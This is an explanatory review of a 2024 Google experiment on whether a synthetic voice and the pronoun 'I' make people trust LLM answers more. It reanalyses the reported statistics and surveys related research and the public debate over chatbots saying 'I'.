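# Human-like cues and trust in AI answers: the experiment of Cohn et al. (2024)

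## How the experiment was built and what it measured

Anthropomorphism is the attribution of human qualities, such as awareness or naturalness, to something non-human. People readily attribute such qualities to chatbots, and designers can encourage this with human-like cues such as a voice, a face or the word "I". In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2024) tested whether a synthetic voice and the word "I" make people trust the answers of a large language model (LLM), the type of AI system behind ChatGPT, more. The online experiment had 2,165 US participants aged 18 to 90. People who heard the answers as well as reading them rated the system as slightly more human-like and its answers as slightly more accurate. The word "I" had no overall effect, though it raised perceived accuracy for answers about medication and lowered it for answers about careers. Neither cue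 changed how trustworthy people rated the system as a whole.

Most of the seven authors worked at Google Research, and they wanted to help guide the design of conversational products. LLMs sometimes invent facts and repeat stereotypes, so a cue that makes an answer more believable regardless of its content could do harm. Designers disagreed about whether products should use human-like cues. Apple's guidelines for its voice assistant Siri advised against personal pronouns, while ChatGPT and Google's Bard used "I" freely. Chatbots that people mostly used through text had also begun to offer speech.

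### Social rules applied to machines

The idea that a voice or a pronoun could matter goes back to Clifford Nass and his colleagues. From the early 1990s, they argued that people unintentionally apply to computers the social rules they use with one another, a theory known as Computers Are Social Actors. Very slight cues seemed to be enough to prompt this. *Anthropomorphism, Agency, & Ethopoeia* (1993) reports that people familiar with computers treated different voices as distinct agents and judged the machines by ordinary social rules, such as the rule that praise of others counts for more than praise of oneself. In *Machines and Mindlessness*, Nass and Moon (2000) described the behaviour as mindless, and their examples included people who applied gender stereotypes to computers.

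Nass and his colleagues distinguished this theory from anthropomorphism, as Heyselaar (2023) explains in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*. They saw anthropomorphism as a conscious belief that a thing has human characteristics, whereas they thought the social response was automatic. If the theory is right, a voice in the Google experiment could make an answer seem more accurate even to someone who would deny that the system resembles a person. A questionnaire about human-likeness records only what people are willing to say they believe.

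The theory is in some doubt. In its best-known experiment, published in 1994, people rated a computer tutor either on the machine that had taught them or on an identical machine in another room. Those who answered on the same machine gave kinder ratings (an average of 5.6 against 4.5), as people tend to do when a teacher asks for feedback face to face. The study had ten people per condition. Heyselaar repeated it with 132 people and found an average of 5.7 in both groups. She suggests that the effect appears only while a technology is new, but concedes that today's participants may assume that networked computers share what they are told. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* argues that the theory should still hold for chatbots, which are newer than desktop computers and have richer social cues, but this still needs evidence. The computer in the 1994 experiment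 had no voice and called itself "this computer", so the failed replication provides little evidence about either of the cues that Cohn and colleagues chose.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot ten questions, and it gets eight right and two wrong. She correctly estimates that it is right about eight times in ten, but she acts on all ten answers. Her neighbour uses the same chatbot, trusts it less, and acts on only five answers, all of them right.

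Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person could lose something. The woman's opinion of the chatbot is an example. Reliance is a behaviour, in her case what she does with the chatbot's answers. Trust and reliance are well calibrated when they match how often the system is right. The woman's trust is well calibrated, but her reliance is not, because she also acted on two wrong answers. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, call it overreliance when a person accepts wrong advice and underreliance when a person rejects right advice, as the neighbour did three times.

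Trust and reliance often rise and fall together, but a person may have to use a system that she distrusts, or may lack the time to use one that she trusts. Lee and See therefore place trust in the middle of a chain taken from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour when circumstances allow. An experiment can measure any of these, but a change in one may not change the next.

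### One trial, twenty times over

Participants used a pseudo-LLM, a simulated chatbot that displayed answers written in advance. *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2026) later re-analysed data from 1,485 of the participants and described the procedure more fully. After a sound check, participants were told that the system could "answer questions about work, health, and general facts".

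On each trial, the participant clicked a button marked "Ask" to send a fixed question, such as "What temperature do I need to cook chicken to?" A sound confirmed the submission, and the question appeared in a speech bubble, as in a messaging app. Three dots then showed in the system's bubble for a second and a half before the answer replaced them. The answer began with "Here's what I found" for half the participants and "Here's what the system found" for the rest. The rest of the answer was the same for everyone; for the chicken question, it was that poultry should reach 165 °F inside.

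Half the participants also heard a synthetic voice read the whole answer aloud while the text was on screen. It was one of Google's American English voices, which sounded female and spoke at a clear, measured pace. The researchers generated the opening phrase separately and joined it to each answer, so it sounded identical every time. For each item, the rating questions appeared after a fixed delay equal to the length of the longer of its two recordings plus three and a half seconds.

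Crossing the two cues gives four versions of the system, and each participant was given only one. With "I", 544 people read the answers and 539 both read and heard them. With "the system", the numbers were 542 and 540. The researchers assigned people to versions at random and balanced the groups by age, region and race or ethnicity. This design can separate the effects of cues that earlier work had often combined. In a 2014 study, Waytz and colleagues gave a self-driving car a name, a gender and a recorded human voice all at once. People trusted the car more, but the study could not show which feature was responsible. In the Google experiment, the voice was a good deal larger as a cue than the pronoun, because it lasted for the whole answer, while the pronoun changed only a word or two in an opening phrase that people saw twenty times.

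The twenty questions came in random order and covered five topics: medication, health, career, travel and cooking. Each topic had one question about a fact, one about a risk, one requesting advice and one requesting an estimate. The chicken question was the one about a cooking fact. The medication advice question was "Should I take the medication Topamax if I'm already taking Tylenol?" The answer was that there are no reported interactions but some might exist, and that the patient should always consult a healthcare provider.

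### What participants rated

| When | What they rated | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| After each answer | How accurate the answer was | Not at all, somewhat, mostly, completely accurate |
| After each answer | How risky an error would be for someone relying on the answer | Not at all risky, neither risky nor unrisky, somewhat risky, extremely risky |
| After each answer | Whether they would check the answer with other sources | No, maybe, yes |
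| At the end | Overall trustworthiness of the system | Five steps from untrustworthy to trustworthy |
| At the end | Five human-likeness items | Five steps each, added up to a score out of 25 |

In Lee and See's chain, the accuracy rating measures a belief, the trustworthiness rating measures an attitude, and the question about checking measures an intention. The experiment did not measure behaviour. Participants did not have to adopt an answer or risk anything on it, and they had no chance to look one up.

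Cohn and colleagues treat the risk question as a dimension of trust, but it fits poorly there because it is about how bad an error would be, not how likely one is. Someone who fully trusts the chatbot could still reasonably say that a wrong dose of an antibiotic would be extremely risky.

The human-likeness items come from the Godspeed questionnaire, which was developed for rating robots. Participants rated the system from fake to natural, machine-like to human-like, unconscious to conscious, artificial to lifelike, and incompetent to competent. The competence item is a weaker measure of human-likeness, because even a pocket calculator is competent, and a person who thinks well of the answers will raise the score without seeing anything human in the system. In the 2026 re-analysis, Cohn and colleagues report that the five items have good internal consistency (a Cronbach's alpha of 0.84, where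 1 would be perfect consistency). That supports adding the items into one score, but a general liking for the system could produce the same consistency.

Participants also judged whether four statements were true or false, including one that the system was honest, and explained in their own words whether the system seemed like a real person. Cohn et al. left these answers for the 2026 re-analysis.

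### How to read the coefficients

Ratings such as "somewhat accurate" and "mostly accurate" have an order, but the distances between them may not be equal. Ordinal regression, a statistical model for such ratings, assumes that each participant has an underlying impression on a continuous scale, which thresholds divide into the available ratings. A positive coefficient means that a condition shifts impressions upwards, making higher ratings more likely.

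The model measures these shifts in log-odds. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a 75% chance has odds of 3, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that number (about 1.1). A 50% chance has log-odds of zero. The University of Virginia Library's *Fitting and Interpreting a Proportional Odds Model* gives the formula for turning the model's output back into probabilities:

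P(rating at or below a step) = e^(t − s) / (1 + e^(t − s))

Here t is the threshold above that step and s is the sum of the coefficients that apply. For perceived accuracy, Cohn and colleagues report thresholds of −3.99, −1.56 and 0.60. Setting s to zero represents a typical participant, averaged over all conditions and topics. The formula then gives about a 2% chance of "not at all accurate", 16% of "somewhat", 47% of "mostly" and 35% of "completely". Most people rated the answers mostly or completely accurate, whichever version they saw.

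Cohn and colleagues used sum coding, which usually gives one condition the value +1 and the other −1, as *How to capitalize on a priori contrasts in linear (mixed) models* (2018) explains. Each coefficient is then the distance from either condition to the midpoint between them, so **the gap between the conditions is twice the coefficient**. For example, if a cue had a coefficient of 0.25 (an invented figure), the gap would be 0.5. On the accuracy scale, the chance of a "completely accurate" rating would then be about 41% with the cue and 30% without it.

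Some researchers use +0.5 and −0.5 instead, which makes the coefficient equal to the full gap. The 2024 paper does not state which values it used, but they were probably +1 and −1. With those values, the uncertainty it reports for the voice's effect on the human-likeness score implies a standard deviation of about 4.35 points. With +0.5 and −0.5, it implies half that. The 2026 re-analysis supports the larger figure, because the lowest quarter of its human-likeness scores ended at 15 and the highest quarter began at 21, which implies a standard deviation of roughly 4.4. The doubling rule applies to the human-likeness score too, but its coefficients are in points out of 25 because Cohn et al. analysed it with ordinary linear regression.

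A topic's coefficient is its difference from the average of all five topics. The interaction coefficient for a cue and a topic is the difference between the cue's coefficient in that topic and its average coefficient across topics. The cue's effect within a topic is therefore twice the sum of its average coefficient and the interaction. If the invented cue had an interaction of −0.10 with travel, its coefficient there would be 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.15, and its effect would be 0.30.

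### Limits of the design

The controls that make the four versions comparable also make the task unlike ordinary use. Participants sent questions that somebody else had written, about drugs and careers that might not have been relevant to them. They could not ask follow-up questions, which several said they would have needed. The experiment used a single, female-sounding voice, so it cannot show whether an effect came from having a voice or from that particular voice. All the participants were English speakers in the United States who had used voice technology before, so the sample excludes people who are new to it.

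The researchers also chose answers that were accurate to the best of their knowledge, so the experiment could not test overreliance. At least one answer was wrong. It gives the height of Hyperion, the California redwood that is the world's tallest tree, as 344 feet, but the tree is about 380 feet tall.

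## What hearing the answer read aloud changed

Cohn and colleagues found that the voice raised two of the five ratings, human-likeness and perceived accuracy, and had no overall effect on the other three.

| Measure | Coefficient for the voice (2024) | Gap between hearing and only reading | Coefficient in the 2026 re-analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-likeness score | 0.36 | 0.72 points out of 25 | 0.27 |
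| Perceived accuracy | 0.10 | 0.20 in log-odds | 0.11 |
| Overall trustworthiness | No significant effect | – | No significant effect |
| Risk of an error | −0.03, not significant | −0.06 in log-odds | No significant effect |
| Intention to check | −0.03, not significant | −0.06 in log-odds | No significant effect |

The one exception to the result on checking was travel questions, where people were slightly more inclined to check when the system both spoke and called itself "I". But that analysis tested 13 interactions, so there was about an even chance that at least one would look significant by luck.

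### How large the effects were

Listeners' human-likeness scores averaged about a sixth of a standard deviation higher than readers'. A randomly chosen listener would have a higher score than a randomly chosen reader about 55% of the time, ignoring ties.

Hearing an answer read aloud raised a typical participant's chance of rating it "completely accurate" from about 33% to 38%, or roughly one more answer in the set of twenty. The chance of rating it "somewhat accurate" or lower fell from about 19% to 16%. These percentages are calculated from the published coefficient and thresholds for perceived accuracy.

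The voice made medication answers seem more accurate, but by less than it did for other topics. The chance of a "completely accurate" rating rises from 27.5% to 29.5% for medication and from about 36% to 43% for health. Cohn and colleagues write that the voice "reduced accuracy for medication and career responses". For medication, this means a smaller increase, because the coefficient is still positive (0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05).

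### How certain the accuracy result is

The 2024 paper reports a standard error of 0.0042 for the voice's effect on perceived accuracy. A standard error estimates how much a result would vary if researchers repeated the experiment with new participants. Dividing the estimated effect by the standard error gives a z value of 22.95. Researchers usually call a result significant when z is above about 2, so a value this large would leave almost no doubt about the effect.

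That standard error is too small to be right, as a short calculation shows, though neither paper makes it. Each participant used only one version of the system, so the test compares two groups of people. Some people rate everything generously and others rate everything harshly, and by chance one group will contain more of the generous ones. Asking each person about more answers does not remove this source of error. The model estimates the variance between participants at 2.44, and with 2,165 participants the standard error should be at least:

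√(2.44 / 2,165) ≈ 0.034

This is eight times the published figure, and it lowers z to about 3. The same formula gives 0.030 for risk and 0.039 for checking, which match the published errors of 0.03 and 0.04, so it fails only for accuracy. The match also suggests that the researchers did code the two conditions as +1 and −1.

Other figures in the accuracy results also look wrong. The threshold between "somewhat" and "mostly" accurate is −1.56 with a standard error of 0.025, which should give a z value of about −62, but the paper reports −366. The most likely cause is a numerical error when the software fitted the model. The coefficient of 0.10 may still be correct. With the larger standard error, the data are compatible with a rise in "completely accurate" ratings of between about 1.5 and 7.5 percentage points.

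In the 2026 re-analysis, Cohn and colleagues used a stricter model that allowed average accuracy ratings to differ between questions and each participant to be more or less generous on particular topics. The coefficient for the voice was 0.11, with an odds ratio of 1.12 (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.22). That interval implies a standard error of about 0.046, close to what the calculation above would give for a smaller sample. The effect also remained when the researchers adjusted for education, gender, race and ethnicity.

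Because of the sum coding, the odds ratio for hearing the answer versus only reading it is 1.12 squared, or about 1.25, with an interval of 1.04 to 1.49. The re-analysis reports no difference between topics in the voice's effect, so the smaller gain for medication may have been due to chance.

The re-analysis used only participants from the original experiment, so it is not a replication. If the people who heard the voice happened to be generous raters, both analyses would show the same false effect. The new model shows that the result does not depend on the faulty standard error, but confirming the effect would require new participants.

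The experiment also found no clear effect of the voice on checking, but the margin of error is wide enough to include a drop as large, in log-odds, as the rise in perceived accuracy. The re-analysis gives some reason to expect a much smaller drop. People were less inclined to check answers that they rated as more accurate (a coefficient of −0.36 for each step on the accuracy scale), but the voice raised the average accuracy rating by less than a tenth of a step. If higher accuracy ratings do cause people to check less, the voice would lower the share who say "yes" to checking by under one percentage point, which is far too little for this experiment to detect.

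### What in the voice did the work

Cohn and colleagues chose the voice as a human-like cue, but it also had other effects. The text stayed on the screen, so listeners received every answer twice, and people tend to find repeated statements more believable. Listeners also heard the whole answer at a steady pace, while readers could skim. A product that speaks may also seem better made. The extra time needed for speech is not an explanation, because both groups waited equally long before rating.

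The 2026 re-analysis gives some support to the idea that the voice made the system seem better made. When Cohn and colleagues analysed the five human-likeness items separately, the voice raised ratings of how human-like and how competent the system seemed. The two effects were about the same size, and neither stayed significant after the demographic adjustments. The voice had no detectable effect on how natural, conscious or lifelike people found the system. Part of the rise in the human-likeness score may therefore be a rise in perceived competence.

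The researchers also coded 400 written responses to the question of whether the system was like a real person. Listeners were more likely than readers to mention its conversational style, and also whether it seemed robotic. The "robotic" category included people who said the system did not sound like a robot, so this result shows only that the voice drew attention to the system's manner. One participant complained that it had "no tones to its voice", while another thought it sounded real.

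Testing a machine-like voice would have helped to separate these explanations. If a flat, mechanical voice raised accuracy ratings as much as a natural one, human-likeness could hardly be the cause. Haresamudram, Torre and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison in *Talking body*, although they measured trust in the whole system. Nearly 800 people watched a video of a travel assistant called Otto, which was either a speaker or a humanoid robot. It had one of four voices: a real man's, the same man's distorted to sound robotic, a modern AI-generated voice or a basic synthetic one. The voice affected how human Otto seemed, but did not significantly affect how much people trusted it.

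This fits the Google experiment, in which human-likeness rose but overall trustworthiness did not. Otto always spoke and always did its job well, so that study could not show whether speech adds anything to text or how people judge individual answers. Other comparisons of human and synthetic voices have had mixed results. Of the four reviewed in *Voice and Choice*, two found virtual characters with synthetic voices less trustworthy and two found no such disadvantage. The human and synthetic voices in these studies often also differed in pitch and pace.

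Cohn and colleagues cite the self-driving car experiment by Waytz and colleagues as consistent with their result. Human-likeness and trust were lowest when people drove themselves, higher when the car drove itself, and highest when it also had a name, a gender and a voice. But that experiment combined several cues and used a real person's voice, so it is weak evidence about the effect of a synthetic voice reading text aloud.

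A closer comparison comes from Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*. In two preregistered experiments with 1,222 people, they presented the same short texts as a static encyclopedia page, a chatbot typing out its answer, or a voice assistant speaking. Half the texts each person saw contained errors. For example, one text advised people who meet a wolf to make loud noises so that the wolf would not notice them. Participants rated how accurate, trustworthy and believable each text was.

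In both experiments, people found the spoken texts more credible than the encyclopedia page and were worse at telling accurate texts from flawed ones. This suggests that speech can do harm when answers are wrong, which the Google experiment could not test. But the spoken version had no text on screen, so people could not go back over a suspicious sentence as listeners in the Google experiment could.

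The typing chatbot is a better comparison for the voice assistant than the encyclopedia page is, partly because even the silent version in the Google experiment looked like a chat. People found the voice assistant significantly more credible than the chatbot in the first experiment but not in the second. It also didn't give them a stronger sense of dealing with an intelligent being, so that sense is unlikely to explain the voice assistant's advantage in the first experiment.

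Conversation may matter even without speech. In the second experiment, people were worse at spotting flawed texts when a chatbot typed them than when they appeared as a static page. *Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* reports a similar result for text alone. People found false health information more credible in a chatbot conversation than in an article, although the two formats did not differ in overall credibility. Both versions of Google's pseudo-LLM would have had this advantage, leaving less room for the voice to increase trust.

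In *Voice Modality, Engagement, and Trust Calibration in Human-AI Co-Creation*, Shi and Xue (2026) offer an explanation that does not depend on human-likeness. They argue that speech feels so effortless that people skip careful thought while feeling that they have done it. Anderl and colleagues' data fit this poorly, because their participants found the spoken texts harder to follow than the written ones. Speech that accompanies text might be different, but no one has shown this yet.

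Anderl and colleagues did find the same split as in the Google experiment between how people judged answers and how they judged systems. Participants said they generally trusted online encyclopedias most, even though they had given the encyclopedia texts the lowest credibility ratings. So how people judge an answer can differ from their opinion of its source. A product team that asked only whether users trusted its assistant could miss an effect on how they judged its answers.

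### When should a chatbot speak?

Cohn and colleagues recommend that designers use a voice only when the model is highly confident that its information is accurate. When that isn't possible, they suggest making the voice sound uncertain and naming the source. They add that a voice could be beneficial, for example by helping patients follow a treatment plan.

The advice to speak answers only when the model is confident goes further than the results. The paper says that a voice can improve "trust and information uptake", but the overall trust rating did not change, and the experiment did not measure uptake or vary how accurate or confident the answers were. The advice is still a sensible precaution, since following it would take little effort and would make the voice a sign of reliability. But it would help only if the model's confidence matched how often it was right. If the model was confidently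 wrong, its errors would gain whatever extra credibility a voice provides.

In *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (2020), participants who used a question-answering system suggested that its voice should change with its confidence. But a pause meant to convey doubt about one answer could make the whole system seem dishonest. In *The Manipulative Power of Voice Characteristics* (2025), a study of synthetic Mandarin voices, one participant said that awkward pauses "suggest hesitation or deception".

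Stokes, Sanker and colleagues (2024), in *Voicing Uncertainty*, tested how speech of this kind affects decisions. They asked 218 people to decide, for each of 12 nights, whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000 from an imaginary budget, and failing to salt before a freeze cost $3,000, so it made sense to salt whenever the chance of freezing was at least a third. Some participants read a forecast full of phrases such as "could potentially", and others heard the same words in one of six synthetic voices, which slowed down and dropped slightly in pitch on words expressing doubt.

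The listeners took more risks than expected by leaving roads unsalted when a freeze was likely, while the readers made more rational choices than expected. The listeners were also more confident in their decisions (85.5 versus 82.4 on a scale from 50 to 100). The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they trusted the forecasts.

Because every voice slowed down in the same way, the study cannot show whether the slowing helped, and speech without it might have done worse. Most listeners also played the recording only once and had to remember several numbers, a problem that text on the screen would solve. Even so, the result suggests that people can hear a carefully hedged answer and still be too confident afterward.

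The evidence for naming sources is better. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions and answers from a fictional chatbot called Theta. Some answers were wrong, and some came with three links. The researchers recorded how often people submitted the same answer as Theta, which is a much more direct measure of reliance than a rating of accuracy.

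| Theta's answer, without an explanation | Agreement without sources | Agreement with sources |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 67.2% | 73.4% |
| Wrong | 78.2% | 68.2% |

Sources therefore reduced both overreliance and underreliance, but more than two-thirds of people still accepted the wrong answers. The benefit was smaller when Theta's answers included an explanation, as most chatbots' answers do. In that case, sources reduced agreement with wrong answers from 82.8% to 76.9%.

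When Theta's answer was wrong, participants who clicked on links reached the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't click. The clickers may have been more careful to begin with. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked. Kim and colleagues had also given them unusually good links, which were real, relevant and mostly accurate.

Ordinary citations can be much worse. Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, watched 20 people use Microsoft's Copilot assistant and found that even unopened citations reassured them. One participant asked about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme and was reassured by a link to a health service website. When the interviewer prompted her to open it, she found a page about a training course, named after sage and thyme, on talking to people in distress.

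Such a small group of mostly students cannot show how common this is, but other work suggests something similar. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) found that naming sources raised trust more than other kinds of explanation, though only for factual or technical questions. They also found that trust did not always match the quality of the answers. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes earlier evidence that citations can increase trust even when they support an answer poorly.

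This matters especially for speech, because a smart speaker can only say the name of a website, which reassures listeners that the answer has a source but gives them no quick way to check it. An app that shows text while it talks, as Google's pseudo-LLM did, can put a working link under the answer.

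## What the word "I" changed

Cohn and colleagues expected "I" to make the system seem more human. Nass and Moon had suggested that people can tell a computer is not a person partly because it never calls itself "I". But in the experiment, "I" had no significant effect on the human-likeness score, on overall trustworthiness, or on the average ratings of accuracy, risk and checking. It made a difference in only two of the five topics, medication and careers, and the two effects went in opposite directions.

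The experiment was large enough to rule out a big average effect of "I". The pronoun groups were as large as the voice groups, so a gap of about 0.4 points out of 25 in the human-likeness score, roughly half the gap for the voice, would have been significant. If the larger standard error calculated for the voice also applies to the pronoun, "I" could have raised or lowered the share of "completely accurate" ratings by up to about 3 percentage points. The voice raised that share by an estimated 5 points.

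### Medication and careers

The first row of this table gives the average coefficient for "I", and the other rows show how much each topic's coefficient differs from that average. Significant results are in bold.

| | Accuracy | Risk of an error | Intention to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all topics | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.03 |
| Medication | **0.05** | **−0.05** | 0.01 |
| Careers | **−0.04** | **0.05** | −0.03 |
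| Health | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Travel | −0.01 | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| Cooking (calculated from the other topics) | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

For accuracy ratings of the medication answers, doubling the coefficient gives a difference of about 0.10 in log-odds between "I" and "the system". This is an odds ratio of about 1.11, so "I" raised the odds of a higher rating by about 11%. A typical participant's chance of choosing "completely accurate" rises from 27.5% to 29.5%. Across the four medication questions, that is one extra "completely accurate" rating for every twelve people.

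For careers, the same chance falls from 45% to 43%. The chance of calling an error "extremely risky" falls from about 25% to 23% for medication and rises from 12.5% to 13.5% for careers.

Cohn and colleagues speculate that "I" made the system sound like an expert on medication, especially as those answers were detailed. For careers, they suggest that "I" made the answers seem more subjective. Neither explanation fits the evidence well. If "I" made the system sound like an expert, it should also have helped with health questions, but the effect there was close to zero, and in the 2026 re-analysis "I" did not affect how competent the system seemed. The career answers were mostly factual, such as one saying that a bachelor's degree in computer science generally takes four years, and "Here's what I found" introduces a search result rather than an opinion.

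The researchers also suspect that people ignored the opening phrase because it was the same every time. That would explain why "I" had no overall effect, but it makes the topic effects harder to believe, since a phrase that people ignore cannot change how they rate medication answers. People may have noticed the phrase only at first. Comparing each person's early and late ratings could test this, because the questions came in random order.

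"The system" is also an odd alternative to "I". Many answers need neither. The one about chicken, for example, could begin with the temperature. The experiment did not test answers in which the chatbot never refers to itself, so it cannot show their effect.

### Whether the topic effects hold up

The very large z values for accuracy, 10.7 for medication and −8.1 for careers, are unreliable because they come from the model with the faulty standard errors. That model gives a standard error of 0.0045 for medication, careers and travel, but about 0.02 for health. All the topics had the same number of questions and the same participants, so the standard errors should be nearly equal, as they are in the risk model. With the standard error for health, z is between 2 and 3 for medication and about −2 for careers.

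Even those values are probably too far from zero. The 2024 model accounted for some people giving higher ratings overall, but not for people reacting differently to particular topics. Someone who distrusts chatbots about medicine will probably mark down all four medication answers, and the model treats that one opinion as four nearly separate pieces of evidence. If chance put more such people in the groups that saw "the system", "I" would appear to raise ratings of the medication answers.

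The risk results have believable standard errors but share this weakness. The medication result would stop being significant if people's reactions to medication questions, relative to their own averages, had a standard deviation of about 0.9 in log-odds. That is quite possible, because their overall tendency to see risk had a standard deviation of about 1.4. People did react differently to topics in the re-analysis, where older participants were more inclined than younger ones to check medication answers and less inclined to check cooking answers.

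People who found an answer more accurate also tended to find it less risky, so a chance difference in one rating would carry over to the other. The opposite shifts in accuracy and risk in both topics therefore add little evidence that the pronoun effects are real. Cohn et al. also ran twelve tests for pronoun effects by topic, across three ratings, and they did not predict in the paper which topics would show them.

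The experiment also had only four questions per topic, so its result for medication may not apply to medication answers in general. "I" might matter for one answer, such as the one about combining Topamax with Tylenol, and not for the other three. A difficult question could not create a gap between the groups by itself, because everyone saw the same questions.

In their stricter 2026 re-analysis, Cohn and colleagues report no effect of "I" on any rating, either overall or within a topic. This weakens the 2024 finding but doesn't refute it. The final models for risk and checking did not include differences in the pronoun's effect between topics, so they could not retest the risk results. The accuracy analysis started from a model that included them, but it had about a third fewer participants, which makes a small effect easier to miss.

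### How the finding grew

Cohn and colleagues describe the result more broadly in some parts of their 2024 paper than in others. In the abstract, they limit the benefit of "I" to one context but leave out the opposite result for careers. In their design advice, they suggest, without mentioning topics, that people find information more accurate and less risky when it comes with human-like cues. That is too broad, because the voice did not affect risk ratings and "I" lowered them only for medication.

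Xiao, Ng and colleagues (2025) went further in *Humanizing Machines*, a framework that advises designers on when to use different kinds of human-like cues. They write that first-person pronouns and emotive language "increase perceived credibility and lower perceived risk", and cite the Google experiment along with two other papers. But that experiment did not test emotive language, and it found no general effect of "I". A designer who followed the framework might add "I" to a careers chatbot to make its advice more credible, although the Google result for careers suggests the opposite effect.

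*Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) cites the same framework when it calls first-person pronouns "relatively innocuous". The two descriptions are hard to reconcile, because "I" would not be innocuous if it made every answer more credible, including wrong ones.

### Other evidence on wording

In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), how certain an answer sounded affected people's reliance on it far more than whether it used "I". People relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's" and 96% of those that began "I am certain it's". Phrases without "I" produced a similar range, from 4% for "It's impossible to say for sure, maybe it's" to 92% for "With high certainty it's".

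Kim, who also led the experiment with the chatbot Theta, compared personal and impersonal doubt more directly in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024). Kim, Liao and colleagues asked 404 people medical questions, and most of them could see answers from a fictional AI search engine. When those answers opened with phrases like "I'm not sure, but...", people had less confidence in the system and agreed with it less often. Their own answers became more accurate, apparently because they accepted fewer wrong ones. Impersonal phrases like "It's not clear, but..." had similar but weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

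Finding a significant effect only for the version with "I" does not prove that it works better than the impersonal one, because the difference between the two effects may not be significant. The phrases also differ in more than the pronoun. "I'm not sure" attributes the doubt to the system, while "it's not clear" could mean that nobody knows. Still, the version with "I" reduced overreliance, so the word does not always make people more trusting.

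In real chatbots, "I" usually comes with other human-like behaviour. Ibrahim and colleagues ran 960 simulated conversations with each of four models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All four used a first-person pronoun in more than half of their messages. The share might be lower for factual questions, because the researchers wrote the opening messages to draw out human-like behaviour, for example by asking about the chatbot's favourite childhood activity. They also counted "we" and "our", which can refer to people in general.

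The same researchers then had 1,101 people talk for 10 to 20 minutes with one of two versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. They instructed one version to say "I", claim feelings and a body, and build a relationship with the user, and the other to avoid all of this. On average, people rated the first version 4.00 out of 5 for human-likeness and the second 3.25. Per item, this gap is about five times as large as the one the voice produced in the Google experiment, although the tasks were very different.

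Since "I" appeared alongside claims of sentience, the pronoun may have contributed very little. Even the version without "I" scored above the midpoint of the scale, so removing the word would not stop people from seeing something human in a chatbot. The researchers did not measure trust.

A 2021 customer service experiment by Seeger and Heinzl did measure trust. As Cohn et al. describe it in the re-analysis, people found a chatbot more human-like and trustworthy when it said "I" and paused before replying. Because this experiment also combined cues, the pause alone could have been responsible.

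Descriptions of AI can also use human-like language. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) analysed responses from 815 people who had read articles about AI. Most read about LLMs or recommendation systems, in versions with or without human terms such as "how they think". Before and after reading, they answered questions on issues such as job losses and human control of AI. On twelve of thirteen measures, the evidence favoured little or no difference between the versions, and on the other it was inconclusive.

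A separate group read articles warning of AI's dangers and became more negative about its effect on society, so the method could detect a change of opinion. Similarly, the effect of the voice in the Google experiment suggests that accuracy ratings could change, even though "I" did not change them on average. But Hou and colleagues did not test a chatbot that called itself "I" or ask whether people believed its answers. They also note that repeated exposure might have more effect than a single session.

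### Should chatbots say "I"?

Cohn and colleagues advise designers to consider alternatives to "I" because the word increased trust in the medication answers. Wrong advice about medication can do serious harm, and a phrase is easy to change. But judging by the same data, replacing "I" with "the system" would make career answers seem more accurate and leave the average across topics unchanged. There is little evidence that the change would stop people from trusting answers too much.

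Many critics want chatbots to stop saying "I" for other reasons. FlowingData (2025) quotes a *New York Times* article by Kashmir Hill in which the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to refusals phrased as personal apologies. He wants the chatbot to explain that OpenAI designed it not to respond to such requests, which makes clear who is responsible. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI platform Hugging Face, agrees. In *Robert: Humanlike chatbots are good for business*, Hindi (2025) reports that Lionel Robert, an expert on human-computer interaction, told the newspaper that dependence on chatbots is a problem for users but "good for business".

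The debate continued in autumn 2026. Hermans (2026), in *Begin maar eens met het verbieden van AI-chatbots*, a column for the Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant*, called for a ban on chatbots that present themselves as an "I". She cited the backlash against the AI actress Tilly Norwood as evidence that public resistance can work. The sociologist Sherry Turkle warned of people becoming "dangerously enmeshed" with human-like chatbots in a *Wired* interview listed by MIT News as *Maybe Chatbots Shouldn’t Get to Say ‘I’ or ‘Me’*. Hills and Henkel (2026), in *Should an AI tutor for kids say “I”?*, asked whether the word could encourage children to form unhealthy relationships with AI.

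These arguments are about responsibility and emotional dependence, which a single session of twenty fixed questions cannot test. A child who talks to a chatbot every day might respond to "I" very differently from an adult who reads "Here's what I found" above a cooking temperature. Others object that the word is dishonest. *The Simple Change Tech Bros Refuse to Make*, an essay in The Common Reader, calls the chatbot's "I" "misleading, even deceptive". That objection, if correct, would apply even if the word had no effect on anyone's ratings.

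The usual defence of "I" is that it makes conversation easier. ChatGPT gave this reason when the essay's author asked it, though its answer is poor evidence. "The system" would sound awkward in a long exchange, but designers could often avoid both terms. Cohn and colleagues mention a 2022 experiment by Qu and colleagues in which users preferred a chatbot's statements to be about "you" instead of "I".

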